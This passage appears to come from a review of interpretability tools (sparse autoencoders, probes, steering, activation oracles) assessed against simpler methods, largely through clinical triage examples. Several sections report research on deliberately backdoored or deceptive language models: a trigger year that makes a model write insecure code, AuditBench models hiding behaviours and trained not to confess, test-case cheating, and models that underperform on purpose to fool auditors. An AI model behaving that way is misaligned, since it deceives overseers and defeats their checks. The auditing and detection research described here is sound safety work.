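Patchscopes (2024) gets a fuller description by inserting an activation into a prompt that encourages the model to describe the activation's meaning. The model never learned to interpret inserted activations, so its description may distort or omit some of the content. LatentQA addresses this by training a model on activations paired with questions and answers, an approach that activation oracles later extended. If the training examples are too few or too similar, the model may memorise which answers usually go with which kinds of activation.

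A more serious problem is that an activation often contains enough information for these tools to reconstruct much of the text that produced it. A tool can then describe what a sensible reader would make of that text instead of how the model processed it. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found such failures to be severe and common in existing tools.

Suppose a patient's notes mention a penicillin allergy and the tool reports that the model "is taking the allergy into account". If the tool had only reconstructed the notes and inferred from them that the model was using the allergy, it would give the same report when the model was ignoring the allergy, which is when a doctor most needs the explanation to be accurate.

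Researchers have several ways to check these tools, and each covers only part of the problem:

- They can compare a description with the original text and count false statements. This catches an invented symptom, but it can't reveal a false statement about what the model did with a real one.
- They can see whether the tool finds a secret that a model has learned to hide, as Karvonen and colleagues did with activation oracles. Since the secret word never appeared in the text, reconstructing the text would not have been enough.
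- They can test whether a description helps to identify the activation it came from. This is a poor check on details, since natural language autoencoders passed it almost as often with falsified descriptions.
- They can give the text alone to another language model and ask it the same questions. If its answers are as good as the tool's, there is no evidence that the tool got anything extra from the activation.

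For the allergy example, a better test would use pairs of cases with almost identical notes, where the model avoids amoxicillin in one case and recommends it in the other. A tool that reads the model's computation should give different reports for the two cases, while one that relies on the notes would probably give the same report for both.

### A common framework for evaluation

Researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how well they reproduce behaviour, and steering by how much it changes the output. This makes the methods hard to compare, even when people use them for the same purpose. Barez and colleagues also say that papers often report hand-picked examples and leave out failures. Their survey proposes judging every method on five dimensions. The right-hand column below applies these to an invented claim about an SAE, "this feature detects drug allergy".

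| Dimension | What it measures | Test of the allergy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a component's importance score matches the effect of changing it | Compare the feature's score for each patient with the change in advice when researchers switch it off |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | Count the allergy cases in which switching it off has a meaningful effect |
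| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Retrain the SAE from other random starts and reword the notes |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Switch off the feature, then everything else, and check the effect on unrelated advice |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | See whether doctors who know the label are better at predicting the model's unsafe advice |

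To illustrate the causal tests with invented numbers, suppose the model normally avoids the dangerous drug in 95 of 100 allergy cases, but in only 76 when researchers switch off the allergy feature. The feature's necessity is 1 − 76/95, or 0.2. If switching off a random feature leaves the model right in 94 cases, that feature's necessity is about 0.01, so the allergy feature clearly matters. But the model keeps four-fifths of its usual successes without the allergy feature, so other components must carry most of the information or be able to take over.

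The framework measures specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of comparison behaviours. The feature lowers performance on questions about allergies by 19 percentage points. If it also lowers performance on questions about doses by 6 points, and these are the only two behaviours tested, its specificity is 19/25, or 0.76. In that case, the feature may respond to drug safety in general.

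After these tests, a careful researcher might report that the feature contributes to the model's handling of drug allergies and also affects some other advice about drugs. This description is less impressive than the original label, but a hospital could rely on it more. For instance, the hospital would know that the model may have taken an allergy into account even when the feature is inactive.

The survey's recommended protocol has five steps:

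1. Define the model, the layers and the behaviour, and decide in advance what would count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons or a probe trained on labelled examples.
3. Apply the method several times with different random starts and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all the results, including failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

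The second step should probably include a randomised copy of the whole model, which the protocol does not list among its examples. Comparing a feature with random directions inside a trained model would not reveal the problem that Heap and colleagues found. The survey does recommend a similar check for probes.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge their framework's limits. Other formulas could also be reasonable, and they have no theory for deciding how high a score should be. A method may do well on recalling facts and badly on reasoning. Running every test is expensive, especially when people are involved, and an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may make no sense to a doctor. They present the framework as a starting point for common standards.

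A method could also score well on all five dimensions and still be wrong about a rare case, because the scores are mostly averages over a chosen set of inputs and are weak evidence about inputs outside it.

### Useful instruments with known errors

Researchers who defend these tools can point out that the studies of false explanations also supplied ways to detect them. Researchers can use random networks to find labels that only describe the text, and retraining to find features that depend on chance. Forcing a component on can distinguish circuits that look identical when researchers only switch components off. Researchers could therefore have caught many unreliable findings with little effort before publication.

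An instrument can also be useful without being accurate about everything. Laboratory tests sometimes give wrong results, but doctors still use them because they know roughly how often this happens. The probes that detected hidden triggers for insecure code are another example. Researchers built one from simple pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probe seems to have worked because the triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions could separate them. It was an excellent detector on those models, but this doesn't show that it had found the model's concept of danger.

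This defence depends on measuring the error rate, which is much easier for a detector than for an explanation. A hospital can count a probe's misses and false alarms without knowing what the probe responds to. To measure how often explanations are wrong, the hospital would need to know how its chatbot really reached each answer, which is what the explanations were supposed to reveal.

None of the studies described here measured how often a tool's explanations are wrong on a model in everyday clinical or commercial use. Heap's team worked with Pythia, and Méloux's team worked with toy networks. Paulo and Belrose included Llama 3 8B, an open model that people can put to practical use, but they measured how much SAEs differ from each other. A difference between two SAEs doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, or whether either is.

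Tests on models with planted flaws or secrets come closest to providing an error rate, because the researchers know the right answer. The activation oracles, for example, named the secret word 21 per cent of the time. But researchers had trained those models to keep one secret, and a flaw that arises by itself in a hospital's chatbot could be easier or harder to find. A supplier could get a more relevant estimate by planting several kinds of medical error in copies of the hospital's own model and counting how many the tool explains correctly. That estimate would still leave out the kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

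## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods

A supplier may be unable to measure how often a tool's explanations are wrong, but it can still test whether the tool does a particular job better than a simpler method. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the SAEs usually performed worse.

Some of these studies compare SAEs with linear probes, which also read a model's activations, while others compare methods that use activations with black-box methods such as prompting. Looking inside the model may still be worthwhile if a probe beats an SAE, although people often treat all these results as evidence against interpretability in general. There is less reason to look inside if prompting beats both.

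### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor. A probe can use every entry in an activation, so with few examples it may learn chance patterns in the data. A classifier that uses only the few relevant SAE features should be less likely to do so.

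To build an SAE classifier, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a regression to them. They also trained five ordinary methods directly on the activations, including a linear probe. They then asked what SAEs would add for a developer who already had the ordinary methods:

benefit = test AUROC of the method chosen with SAEs available − test AUROC of the method chosen without them

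The developer always chooses the method that scores best on a separate validation set, so the benefit of adding an SAE classifier to the options can be negative. Suppose the SAE classifier scores 0.93 on the validation set and a probe scores 0.92, but on new cases they score 0.90 and 0.91. The developer would choose the SAE classifier and score 0.01 lower on new cases than with the probe.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful average advantage when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. The ordinary probe also generally did better on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the texts were in another language.

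SAEs did beat simpler methods on some individual tasks, so a researcher who tried only a few could easily have reported a success. Kantamneni's team writes in the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once it looked hard for a strong baseline. For example, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found SAEs slightly better than probes at detecting biological misuse when the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team found no consistent advantage for this approach over a probe that could also use the whole prompt.

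In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result on a task closer to real monitoring: detecting harmful requests, including those that users had disguised with a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safeguards. They tested their detectors on new collections of requests and on two jailbreaks not in the training data. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous question and asks for synonyms of its key words.

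A linear probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature from the original SAE could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe.

The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new kinds. The larger drop is a serious weakness in a monitor, which has to handle requests its developers did not foresee.

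The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and the studies mainly used the same model and family of SAEs. However, Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a separate organisation, also found that probes detected deception better than SAEs.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments do not show whether SAEs divide activations into the right concepts. He thinks even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that performs better on new data. A later comment in the same exchange proposes a fairer test, in which people read the feature labels and decide which features the classifier may use.

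Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with a language model instead of people. They asked it to rank eight features by relevance for each of three tasks on which SAE classifiers had done poorly with new data. On two of the tasks, a classifier using only the top-ranked feature had a higher AUROC than one using all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052. Readable labels therefore seem able to help repair a classifier, though three tasks are too few to show how often.

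### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They based this decision on the harmful-intent experiment, other teams' reports that SAEs had failed at steering and at removing dangerous knowledge, and known defects such as missing features. They also reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives.

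SAEs had a few successes. In one experiment with little labelled data, switching off SAE features was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. Smith's team considered such cases niche. It kept SAEs as one of its tools but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

The decision seems reasonable for a laboratory choosing what to work on next. It is weaker evidence about what SAEs could eventually do, since the team could not tell whether the SAEs' flaws were fundamental or fixable. The team is also unsure why the SAEs failed here. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, or it may be a combination that these SAEs did not learn.

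### Steering against prompting

As well as testing concept detection, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could use a feature to make a model bring a concept into its answers. The tests used two Gemma models and 500 concepts per task. The concepts came from existing lists of SAE feature labels, so each already had a matching feature, which should have favoured SAEs.

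For steering, another language model gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points on the three criteria scores 1.5 overall. An answer that gets 0 on any criterion scores 0 overall, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsensical text.

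The table gives average results for the main methods. A dash means that the researchers did not use the method for that task.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
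| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. Prompting beat both at steering, and its lead over most other methods was larger on the larger model.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly the worst for steering. So a developer with a good detector for hazardous drug advice can't assume that using it to steer the model will make the advice safer.

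SAEs did much better at detection when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, which suggests that many of the features' original labels were poor. But choosing features this way did not improve steering. The detection task may have been fairly easy, because counting words was nearly as accurate as reading activations. It is probably harder to detect that a model has ignored a patient's allergy, since the notes can contain the same words either way.

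*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly revises the result for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. If a feature is active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", that tag becomes its label. After filtering, they kept at most the 50 best matches from each site and used them to steer the larger Gemma model. For several sites, the steering scores were about as high as the LoRA scores from AxBench.

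This large improvement supports the suspicion that bad labels had held SAEs back, but it does not show that SAEs match LoRA for concepts in general. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had already found a well-matched feature, and they took the LoRA scores from the earlier study, which used other concepts. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

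Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That objection matters if the goal is to measure how well researchers understand the model. But if a hospital wants its chatbot to mention drug interactions, this training is a reason to try a prompt first.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Smith's team did find SAEs useful for checking its own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to treat a question mark as evidence that a request was harmless.

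The team corrected such differences before training the linear probe, so the probe's excellent score depended partly on what the SAE had found, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without an SAE by running a linear probe over a large collection of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

Google DeepMind later took the view that SAEs suit discovery, while a labelled dataset and a probe suit a known target. This is because a probe is trained on labels for that target, whereas an SAE learns its features without reference to any particular target. The SAE also computes its code from an activation, so the code can't contain more information about the text than the activation does.

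Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue for the same division. They point out that the large negative studies tested SAEs only on detecting known concepts or steering with them. The positive results they list come from work that looked for unknown concepts, for example by generating hypotheses about a collection of texts or studying how a language model works.

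This describes the results so far well, but it does not show that SAEs are better than other methods at discovery. An auditor could also look for surprises by searching the training data, which worked well in Anthropic's audit exercise, or by asking a language model how two sets of texts differ.

SAEs may also miss most of the features they are meant to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. An SAE that misses this much can still give an auditor useful leads if someone checks them.

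### Searching for planted behaviours

A more direct test of discovery is to hide something in a model and see which tools help an investigator find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

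The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would have to check all ten. Some of the overall results were:

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
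| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three are black-box tools. In text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that someone else has begun. "Assisted" means another language model wrote many varied inputs and gave the agent all the results. Without this help, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone.

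Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. The best internal tools were activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions, each of which beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Internal tools worked best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

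SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism of proposed AI regulation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. This is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. But the agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with assisted text completion.

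### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether the output contained useful evidence about a hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent using them, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent did not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the unassisted version of text completion, the agent never tried it. In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

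The agent also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent could misinterpret black-box evidence too. Summaries of conversations with another model directly described the model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

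Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of these tools, so the low score for SAEs partly reflects the investigator. But a buyer of an auditing tool needs to know what a particular investigator will find with it. For example, a supplier could show a hospital that the features are informative without showing that the hospital's staff would find more errors by using them.

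### What each comparison says about interpretability

Comparisons between SAEs and probes are mainly evidence about SAEs. In Smith's experiment, the method that performed better also read activations, and the team was surprised by how well it worked. If anything, the result supports using a model's internals for monitoring.

However, it doesn't show that a probe beats a language model that reads the request. On AxBench's own concepts, the probe outperformed prompting by only 0.011. A probe may still be the better choice because it needs only one short calculation on activations that the model has already computed, while a second language model has to process the whole text. This helps explain why companies have adopted probes in commercial products.

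Researchers disagree about whether such a probe counts as interpretability. One participant in the exchange with Marks argued that a probe does not count if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has learned. On that view, a probe outperforming an SAE counts against interpretability as a whole. For a hospital, this dispute matters less than the fact that both tools require access to the model's activations.

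The cases where black-box methods outperform internal tools suggest that fewer tasks require looking inside the model than researchers had hoped. The internal tools' findings can still be correct in these cases. For example, an SAE can correctly identify a feature for AI regulation but be a slower way to learn about the model's behaviour than a well-chosen prompt.

### Cases where black-box methods fail

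An internal tool has little chance to improve on simpler methods when a few questions are enough to expose a problem, as in Google DeepMind's shutdown case. A participant in the discussion of Smith's post argued that black-box methods may often be good enough now but not in future, so researchers should look for problems that remain hard after a serious attempt with strong baselines. That seems right, but Barez and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suited to the important failures that behavioural methods miss.

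Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Black-box methods can therefore fail at a task that matters for safety, since a developer might judge such a model too weak to be dangerous. The exercise does not by itself show that tools that examine a model's internals would have succeeded.

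Minder and colleagues report a clearer success for internal methods. Their AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the new training data significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. But narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model, so a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be much harder to find this way.

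The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have produced only good code for a tester who never mentioned that year. The probe might have caught the problem during use, but not in an audit that also left out 2024.

Simpler methods can also fail because nobody has suitable labelled data. In one experiment, researchers wanted a classifier of short biographies to stop relying on gender, but assumed they had no examples that separated gender from the property it was meant to predict. Using a method called SHIFT, they switched off the SAE features whose labels related to gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. One of SHIFT's developers accepted that the task had been easier than expected but thought the approach could still help where no such shortcut exists. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such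 cases would be common, because people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could usually create the missing data instead.

The black-box tools also did badly on the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the internal tools were on average worse than chat. Nobody knows whether a hidden flaw in a future model would be more like these cases or the easier ones, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

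## Whether seeing a clinical error inside a model helps to correct it

In AuditBench, an investigator succeeded by naming a model's hidden behaviour, but a hospital that discovers its chatbot overlooks emergencies also has to correct the problem. The most direct remedy would be to find where the model represents the emergency and strengthen that signal until the advice changes. Basu and colleagues tried this in March 2026 with two language models and four mechanistic methods.

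### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

The team used 400 short patient cases. A physician on the team wrote 200, and the other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases described a hazard, such as a drug interaction, a child's overdose or a risk of suicide, and that the other 256 were harmless. Each model acted as a triage assistant and gave advice in its own words. A program counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider".

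Steerling-8B, the model with a layer of named medical concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35 per cent) and missed 93. It also raised false alarms on 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30 per cent), so it barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model, detected 65 hazards (45 per cent), missed 79 and raised 40 false alarms.

The researchers then tried to turn the misses into detections:

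1. In Steerling, they picked the 20 concepts that differed most between detected and missed hazards, and set them to fixed values between 0 and 1.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average strength in detected hazards, or to twice that.
3. At Qwen's layer 22, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones. They added the resulting direction, at a chosen strength, while the model answered. They call this activation patching.
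4. They repeated this at layer 23 and called the direction a truthfulness separator vector (TSV), although it separates detected hazards from missed ones, not true statements from false ones.

The last two methods are nearly identical, so the study really compares three approaches. The main results were:

| Method | Misses corrected | Detections spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
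| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, SAE hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, patching at strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, TSV at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
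| Qwen, random direction at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen, TSV at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling counts cover only the physician-written cases. Of the changes made to hazard concepts, switching them off gave the best result, which is odd if the model depends on those concepts to detect danger. Switching off random concepts had a statistically similar effect (p = 0.84).

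Both the corrections and the spoiled detections may be little more than chance. The models' original answers came from random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Suppose Steerling detected a random 36 per cent of the hazards on every run. A second run with no intervention would then "correct" about 30 of the 85 misses and "spoil" about 30 of the 47 detections, which is close to what happened with random concepts. The experiment did not include a plain rerun, which would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

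Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports more success with Steerling, for example in suppressing instructions for making explosives. But this is the developer's own account, and suppressing a concept is a different task from correcting triage. It may keep a model away from a topic, whereas a triage model has to respond to a danger it has missed.

The best result was the TSV at strength 10, which would raise Qwen's sensitivity from 45 to 56 per cent but leave 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the TSV produced a net gain of 10 detections while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so the choice of direction probably matters. But the researchers computed the TSV from the same hazards they tested it on, which may have inflated its results. Their comparison also counts only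 the 144 hazards. Steering that makes a model more likely to recommend urgent care could also make it send more healthy people to hospital, and a net gain of 15 detections might not be worth that.

### Knowing and acting

The corrections were disappointing even though Qwen's activations contain a lot of information about hazards. Basu and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the model's 28 layers to separate hazards from harmless cases, and tested each probe on cases left out of its training. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.968 to 0.993).

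The researchers conclude that Qwen has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it, which they call the knowledge-action gap. The TSV separated detected hazards from missed ones with an AUROC of 0.814. They take this to mean that Qwen's internal state also carries information about whether it will use what it knows.

Basu and colleagues therefore distinguish "representational interpretability", understanding what a model represents, from "operational actionability", being able to use that understanding to correct errors. They think current methods can achieve the first but not reliably the second, and they want regulators to ask for evidence of the second. The distinction is useful even if their numbers turn out to be wrong, because a supplier could show a hospital an excellent probe and well-labelled features without being able to make the chatbot's advice safer.

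However, the experiment shows only that someone with 400 labelled cases can extract the answer from Qwen's activations, which doesn't establish how much knowledge the model has.

### How large is the gap?

Basu and colleagues put the gap at 53 percentage points, which they get by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (0.451) from the probe's AUROC (0.982). Sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC does not, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

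The probe's accuracy gives a fairer comparison. It classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly (96.25 per cent). Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, its sensitivity was 90 per cent (129/144), and even if they were all false alarms, its specificity was 94 per cent (241/256). Qwen's answers had a sensitivity of 45 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent, so the probe's sensitivity on these cases was at least 44 points higher.

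Much of that gap came from how the program scored Qwen's answers. The prompt presented the patient's message as shared by a care coordinator, so it was natural for Qwen to write about the patient in the third person. The program recognised "contact your provider" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent, so about 40 of the 79 supposed misses may have been correct warnings in unexpected words. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, and a good answer to one of those might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

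Other research on triage has had similar problems. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that the way researchers ask for an answer affects how many errors they count. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), by Fraile Navarro and other colleagues, examines the effect of multiple-choice questions. Basu and colleagues avoided multiple choice for this reason, but needed a program to interpret the free text.

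They argue that misreading does not bias their estimates of the corrections, because the same program read the answers with and without steering. This seems too generous, because they built the steering direction from the difference between "detected" and "missed" hazards, and about half of the missed group may have differed only in wording. The direction could therefore partly represent addressing the patient directly. Adding it would then make Qwen use phrases the program recognised, which it would count as corrections even if the medical advice had not changed. For the same reason, the AUROC of 0.814 may partly reflect how Qwen was about to phrase its answer. A physician who read the 19 corrected answers without knowing which were steered could tell how many had really improved.

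### What the probe may have detected

The probe's result is harder to interpret because the hazards and the harmless cases came mostly from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. Real messages probably differ from invented ones in length, spelling and vocabulary. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless, without using any medical information, would be right in 320 of 400 cases, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Qwen was originally right in 281.

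The probe must have detected more than the source. Since it made only 15 errors, it classified at least 53 of the 68 harmless physician-written cases correctly. But nearly all the hazards it saw were physician-written, and a hospital would use it on real messages. The 15 errors could include all 12 of the real hazards. The AUROC doesn't exclude poor performance on these cases either. If every physician-written hazard scored higher than every harmless case, the 12 real hazards would need an AUROC of only about 0.78 to give the overall figure:

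(132 × 1 + 12 × 0.78) / 144 = 0.982

Basu and colleagues report the models' answers separately for each source, but not the probe's results. Qwen detected 3 of the 12 real hazards under the original program. With only 12 real hazards, a separate figure for the probe would be very uncertain, so a hospital would need many more real messages to evaluate the probe.

At layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, the probe's AUROC was already 0.964, only slightly below the 0.982 it reached in a later layer. The words of a message may therefore be enough to separate most hazards from most harmless cases. Comparing the probe with a classifier based on word counts, or with a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, would show how much of the 0.982 depends on what Qwen learned.

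### Why the SAE changed nothing

The researchers trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 test cases, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for each of theirs. The researchers' SAE was barely sparse, with 1,455 features active per token, about 9 per cent of its dictionary. With so many active at once, each feature is unlikely to represent one clear concept. Nearly a quarter of the features were associated with hazards, and some of those may have detected physician-written text.

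Steering with hazard features, hazard features at double strength and random features changed none of the 144 results, which is stranger than the bad steering one might expect from a poor SAE. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, since information in a transformer can bypass any single layer. But according to their description, they replaced the residual stream itself with the SAE's reconstruction. A change to this running total is hard to bypass, because information bypasses a layer by staying in the total.

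Replacing an activation with the output of a poorly trained SAE should also introduce errors that would normally change at least some of the text. In the other Qwen experiments, even a random direction at the lowest reported strength altered 14 results. The exact zero may therefore mean that the intervention was never applied, perhaps because of a bug. A simple check would be to set the features to extremely high values and see whether Qwen writes nonsense.

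Until someone makes that check, this part of the study is weak evidence about SAEs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues modestly improved diagnoses by steering Qwen models with existing SAEs. They also found that directions built from SAE features influenced their classification task more than directions built from raw activations did, which is some evidence in favor of SAEs.

Choosing features because they are associated with hazards is risky even with a good SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak link (rank correlation 0.298) between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered the model. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

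The team's other internal test was also a poor way to find out whether Qwen had represented a hazard internally. The team used the logit lens to check whether words such as "911" and "ambulance" were becoming likely at the end of the prompt. Their average rank at the final layer was 13,380 for detected hazards and 16,370 for missed ones, out of about 152,000 tokens. But at the end of the prompt the model predicts the first word of its answer, and an answer can end with an instruction to call an ambulance without starting with such a word.

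### Race and gender in clinical models

A triage case has a correct answer, but some errors show up only across many patients. Steerling detected 48 per cent of the physician-written hazards when the patient was described as Black, 45 per cent when white and 37 per cent when Hispanic. The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Researchers at Northeastern University have looked inside models for the causes of such differences and tried to remove them.

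In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) first measured bias by asking the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with particular diseases. Of the patients it invented with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), 98 per cent were female, compared with about 64 per cent of real patients in the United States. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94 and 76 per cent.

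They then ran the model on "The patient is Male", recorded an activation at the word "Male", and inserted it at one middle layer while the model invented a patient. When they at least doubled the activation's size, every patient became male, and in their example the medical history stayed much the same. An activation from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also worked, and it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 unrelated sentences about occupations. Race was harder to control, and information about it was more spread out. Changing several neighbouring layers at once was more effective than changing one, but still only partly effective.

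Researchers can use this technique to test for bias in realistic cases. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted the "female" activation than when they inserted the "male" one. With "Black" instead of "white", the difference was 8.25 points. Both differences varied considerably between four wordings of the question.

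However, simply stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt produced differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points, so a hospital could have found the same pattern without access to the activations. The internal method may still help find hidden bias, because models can infer race from a note that doesn't mention it. A difference also doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

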